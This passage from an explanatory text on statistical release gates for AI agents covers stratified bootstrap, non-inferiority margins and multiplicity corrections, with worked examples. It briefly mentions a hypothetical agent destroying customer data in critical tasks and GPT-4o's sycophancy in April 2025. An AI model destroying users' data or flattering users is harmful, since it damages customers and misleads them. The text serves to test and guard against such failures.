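| | Old agent | New agent | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks passed (of 950) | 855 (90%) | 893 (94%) | +4 points |
| Critical tasks passed (of 50) | 49 (98%) | 43 (86%) | −12 points |
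| All tasks passed (of 1,000) | 904 (90.4%) | 936 (93.6%) | +3.2 points |
| Critical failures | 1 | 7 | +6 |

Critical tasks make up 5% of the test, so their 12-point decline lowers the average by 0.6 points, while gains on routine tasks raise it by 3.8. If its routine results stayed the same, the new agent could fail 39 of the 50 critical tasks and still match the old agent's average.

At these rates, if the company handles 10,000 requests a day in the same proportions, the new agent would complete 380 more routine tasks a day and destroy customers' data in 60 more cases. It is the better choice only if destroying a customer's data is less than about six times as bad as leaving a routine task unfinished. Comparing the agents by their averages treats the two failures as equally bad.

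### Resampling within groups

The routine and critical tasks are two strata, or groups. An ordinary bootstrap of the 1,000 tasks would draw a varying number of critical tasks, usually between 37 and 64. A stratified bootstrap samples from each group separately, so it always draws 950 routine tasks and 50 critical ones. Keeping these numbers fixed matters more for smaller groups. If only three of the 1,000 tasks were critical, about 5% of ordinary resamples would contain none of them.

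In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) use this method to evaluate their company's detector for malicious instructions. Their data come from 16 public benchmarks, some of which contain only attacks and others only harmless text. They resample separately within each combination of source and label (attack or harmless), so that rare combinations don't drop out of a resample.

A stratified bootstrap keeps the critical tasks in every resample, but a release decision based on the average can still overlook worse performance on them. For the two agents above, the bootstrap interval for the improvement in the average would be roughly 0.8 to 5.6 points, even without the gain in precision from pairing. This interval correctly shows that the average has improved. If the critical group had no failures, the bootstrap would give its failure rate the misleading zero-width interval described earlier.

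Changing the weights helps only partly. Goehausen and Sousa also report averages that give each source equal weight, and they take a large gap between these and the pooled results as a sign that performance is uneven. With equal weight for the routine and critical groups, the old agent would score 94% and the new one 90%, which reverses the ranking. But if the new agent had passed 96% of the critical tasks, still fewer than the old one, it would score 95% and rank higher again. Any average lets enough improvement in one group make up for a decline in another. If the company doesn't accept that tradeoff, it needs a separate condition for the critical group.

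### A gate with three conditions

A release gate is a written condition that test results must meet before a system is released. For an agent with critical tasks, the gate should set a maximum for the failure rate in each critical group, the increase in that rate since the last version, and any decline in the overall average.

| What the gate limits | Example | Decision it prevents |
|---|---|---|
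| Upper bound on the failure rate in each critical group | At most 1% for destroying data, 5% for wrong charges | Releasing a dangerous agent because its average is high |
| Upper limit on the increase in that rate | At most 0.5 points for destroying data, 2 points for wrong charges | Accepting a serious decline because the rate is still below its limit |
| Lower limit on the change in the overall average | No worse than −1 point | Releasing an agent that is safe but much less useful |

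The new agent clearly fails the condition on destroying data. But 50 tasks are too few for any agent to pass it.

| Critical failures | Lower bound | Upper bound | Result for a limit of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 50 | 6.8% | 24.7% | Fail |
| 1 of 50 | 0.1% | 9.1% | Unresolved |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 5.8% | Unresolved |
| 0 of 299 | 0% | Just under 1% | Pass |

Both bounds are one-sided at 95%. A result fails if its lower bound is above the limit, passes if its upper bound is at or below the limit, and is unresolved otherwise. The old agent's single failure in 50 therefore does not prove that the agent is safe enough, even though customers are already using it.

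The limit on the increase is a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that the company will tolerate. An ordinary comparison starts by assuming that the versions are equally good and looks for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test starts by assuming that the new version is worse by at least the margin Δ, and the new version passes only if the data rule this out:

upper limit of (new failure rate − old failure rate) < Δ.

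Suppose both versions attempt the same 600 tasks that involve charging customers. The old one fails 12 and the new one 15. Six of these failures are on the same tasks, so the new version alone fails nine tasks and the old version alone fails six. The increase is 3/600, or 0.5 points. Only the 15 tasks with different results contribute to its standard error, which is

√(15 − 3²/600) / 600 = 0.65 points.

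The one-sided upper bound is 0.5 + 1.645 × 0.65, or about 1.6 points. The new version passes with a margin of 2 points, but with a margin of 1 point the result would be unresolved. The new version's failure rate has an upper bound of 3.8%, also below the 5% limit.

A smaller margin requires many more tasks. If two equally good versions give different results on 2% of tasks, the test needs about 310 tasks to give the new version an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 2 points, and about 1,240 with a margin of 1 point. The company has to set the margin, like the failure limit, before testing, based on how many additional incidents it would accept.

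The absolute limit and the margin also each block releases that the other would allow. If each release may be one percentage point worse than the last, ten releases can add ten points to the failure rate without exceeding the margin. An absolute limit stops this gradual decline. But with only an absolute limit of 5%, a version could raise the rate of wrong charges from 0.5% to 4% and still pass, given enough test tasks. The margin adds nothing if it is as large as the absolute limit. For example, with a 1% limit and a one-point margin, any version that meets the limit is at most one point worse than the last.

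### Why "no significant difference" is not a pass

Many teams use an easier rule and release the new version unless it is significantly worse. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) shows the danger of this rule. It tested whether four language models give better help when they receive a description of the user's current state, such as how focused the user is. In some conditions, the models also received instructions on how to adapt their answers to that state.

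Safety failures were rare, occurring in 13 of 360 cases. But there were 6 failures in the 72 cases with the added instructions and only 1 in the 72 cases in the comparison condition. The difference was 6.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.6 to 15.7. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, gave a p-value of 0.116, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A team using the easier rule would release the instructions, even though the data are compatible with the failure rate rising by more than 15 points. The instructions would fail a non-inferiority test with a margin of 2 points, because even the one-sided upper limit is about 14 points. Arroyo Gallego and colleagues call their study exploratory and flag the imbalance for follow-up, which seems right given such sparse data.

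The sample was too small to detect most differences of this size. If the true failure rates were 1 in 72 and 6 in 72, a study with 72 independent cases in each condition would find a significant difference only about 31% of the time. The rule is even more lenient with smaller tests. With ten cases per version, four failures by the new version and none by the old give a p-value of 0.087, so an agent that failed 40% of the time in the test would pass. The rule therefore gives companies an incentive to test less. Under a non-inferiority test, a smaller sample makes it harder to pass because it widens the interval.

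In the data-destruction example, the easier rule also depends on which test the team uses. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.059 for seven failures against one, so a team that used it would find no significant difference. But both versions attempted the same tasks, and an exact paired test gives 0.031 if the old agent's one failure is also among the new agent's seven, or 0.070 if it isn't.

Arroyo Gallego and colleagues applied the stricter standard to correctness. The instructions reduced the cost of single-turn answers by 22 to 47%, but they couldn't rule out that the answers had become less correct. They therefore describe the saving as a change in resource use and don't claim that the models became more efficient.

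### When every condition must pass

Multiplicity, the problem that more tests create more chances for a wrong conclusion, doesn't increase the risk of a false release if the team fixes all the gate's conditions in advance and the agent has to pass every one. An agent that should not be released violates at least one condition. If the team tests that condition at the 5% level, the agent will pass it by luck at most 5% of the time, and the other conditions can only make a release less likely. This holds even when results in different groups are related.

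Good agents fail more often when they must pass every condition. If an agent has a 90% chance of passing each of ten independent conditions, it has only a 35% chance of passing all ten (0.9¹⁰). To have an 80% chance of passing all ten, it needs a 97.8% chance of passing each. In practice, the conditions will probably be related because one bug can affect several groups, and this usually makes the chance of passing all ten higher than 35%.

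Even rare failures can make an agent fail a release test when it must pass in every critical group. Suppose an agent fails on average once in 1,000 runs in each of ten critical groups, and the highest acceptable failure rate is 1%. If the team tests each group with 299 runs and allows no failures, the agent passes in all ten groups only 5% of the time. With 628 runs per group and up to two failures allowed in each, it passes in all ten 77% of the time. That takes 6,280 runs in total instead of 2,990, so a team should require these tests only for groups in which failures cause serious harm.

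A strong result on one condition must not make up for a weak result on another. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) tested filters for AI systems that answer biology questions. A filter had to intervene more often on questions that called for a refusal than on matched harmless ones, and the upper bound on its intervention rate for harmless questions had to be at most 20%. On 104 new pairs of questions, both filter policies met the first requirement but failed the second, with upper bounds of 51.8% and 40.9%, so Mahato confirmed neither policy.

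### When a correction is needed

The argument for testing each condition at 5% applies to one agent and one decision. If a team tests ten bad candidates, the chance that at least one passes by luck can reach 40%, as with the ten prompts described earlier. To keep that chance to at most 5%, the team can divide the 5% error probability by the number of candidates (the Bonferroni correction) and test each one at 0.5%. Showing a failure rate below 1% then requires 528 runs without a failure instead of 299.

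A team also needs a correction if it publishes a separate claim for each group, such as "safe for payments" and "safe for deleting files". Each claim can be wrong even if the others are right, as with the bounds for Google's 11 tests.

Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, faced both problems. Their method turns a medical-image classifier's probabilities into a recommended action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. A serious error is a harmful recommendation for a patient with a severe condition, for example routine follow-up for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each candidate policy must pass two tests, one for including the right diagnosis among the possible ones and one for serious errors across all severe cases. They also test serious errors separately for each severe disease.

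Li and Yu divide the 5% error probability among all policies and all tests. In the skin-lesion data, each test receives only about 0.0037%, which implies roughly 1,350 tests. The data contained 42 cases of squamous-cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, and the selected policy made no serious errors on them. An ordinary upper bound for 0 of 42 would be 6.9%, but the corrected bound is 21.6%. With a limit of 5%, Li and Yu certify the policy for severe cases overall but not for this cancer. Certifying it for this cancer would take about 200 cases with no serious errors, compared with 59 without the correction.

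The method still allows someone to use a policy after the safety claim for a group has been refused, as long as nobody says the policy is safe for that group. This makes sense for a report on what the evidence supports. But if an agent can destroy data, a refused claim should block its release, or at least lead the company to remove its ability to delete files.

Li and Yu also found a case in which the average got worse while serious errors became much rarer. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 collection, their method reduced serious errors from 4.68% to 0.54%. However, the average penalty for its recommendations, on a scale based on experts' preferences, tripled from 0.391 to 1.181. Always choosing the safe action would have given an average penalty of 2.935. A company that looked only at the average penalty would have rejected the method, even though it made fewer serious errors.

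### Seven gates in a radiotherapy study

In *Fail-closed conformal multiresolution error control for conservative three-dimensional dose remapping*, Wang (2026) used a gate that required every condition to pass. In radiotherapy, doctors may need to add up radiation doses from several sessions even though the patient's body has changed shape between them. Wang's program transfers a dose from one three-dimensional grid to another and estimates its own numerical error. If the estimated error is too large, the program repeats the calculation with more sample points. If the error is still too large, it gives no result.

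Wang fixed seven conditions before running the program on 400 artificial cases. The limits in the table are one-sided at 95%.

| Condition | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Complete data | Exactly 400 valid records | 400 |
| Error estimates correct overall | Lower limit at least 90% | 97.1% |
| Error estimates correct for each of four types of deformation | Lower limit at least 80% for each type | Passed |
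| Released results with too large an error | Upper limit at most 2.5% | 0 of 388; upper limit 0.77% |
| Share of cases with a released result | Lower limit at least 85% | 95.2% |
| Computing work, relative to always using the most sample points | Average at most 0.75, upper limit below 0.85 | 0.58; upper limit 0.62 |
| Conservation of mass and energy | Discrepancy at most 10⁻¹² | Passed |

The condition on released results stops the program from passing by withholding every difficult case. An agent test needs a similar condition on task success, and the radiology study reported task success for the same reason. The condition for each type of deformation gives the smaller groups only limited protection, since a type with 100 cases would pass with 13 wrong error estimates.

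Wang then ran the program on 120 more difficult cases from a different source. It released 113 results, and one had too large an error. The upper bound for 1 of 113 is 4.1%, so the program would not have met the 2.5% limit on these cases. Wang had planned this part only as a description, so it couldn't change the verdict. All the cases were artificial, and Wang doesn't claim that the program is safe for patients.

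### The cost of testing critical groups

Separate conditions require more critical tasks, which are often expensive because testers have to build a copy of the data that the agent can safely destroy. The company can still keep the total at 1,000 by replacing some routine tasks with critical ones, since the test doesn't have to match the proportions in which customers request tasks. The table assumes that the agent passes 94% of routine tasks.

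| Critical tasks | Routine tasks | Critical failures allowed for a 1% limit | 95% margin for the routine pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | Too few tasks to pass | ±1.5 points |
| 299 | 701 | 0 | ±1.8 points |
| 473 | 527 | 1 | ±2.0 points |

With 299 critical tasks, the routine pass rate becomes only slightly less precise, and the agent can now pass the critical condition. To calculate the overall average, the company has to restore the original proportions:

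0.95 × routine pass rate + 0.05 × critical pass rate.

For the new agent's pass rates of 94% on routine tasks and 86% on critical tasks, this gives 93.6%, as before. Counting the passes among all 701 routine and 299 critical tasks would give about 91.6%.

Unequal sampling doesn't solve the problem if there are ten critical groups or if the limit is far below 1%. The result will then often be unresolved, and the company should decide beforehand what to do in that case. It can run more tests under a stopping rule that accounts for checking the results more than once, release the agent without the tools that can destroy data, or require a person to approve each deletion. Mahato's study also did not count such outcomes as passes. It used the label "infeasible" for filters that could not meet the limit at any setting, and "incomplete" for a planned test that never ran because the model was unavailable.

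A warning from testers can also count as an unresolved result, even without numbers to support it. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers noticed that something was wrong with GPT-4o, and a fairly small test could have checked their suspicion. Suppose the old version was sycophantic in 10% of conversations that invited sycophancy, and the new one in 30%. With 100 such conversations per version, OpenAI would have had about a 95% chance of finding a significant difference. If it had found none, it could still have held the update until it ruled out an increase larger than a margin set in advance.
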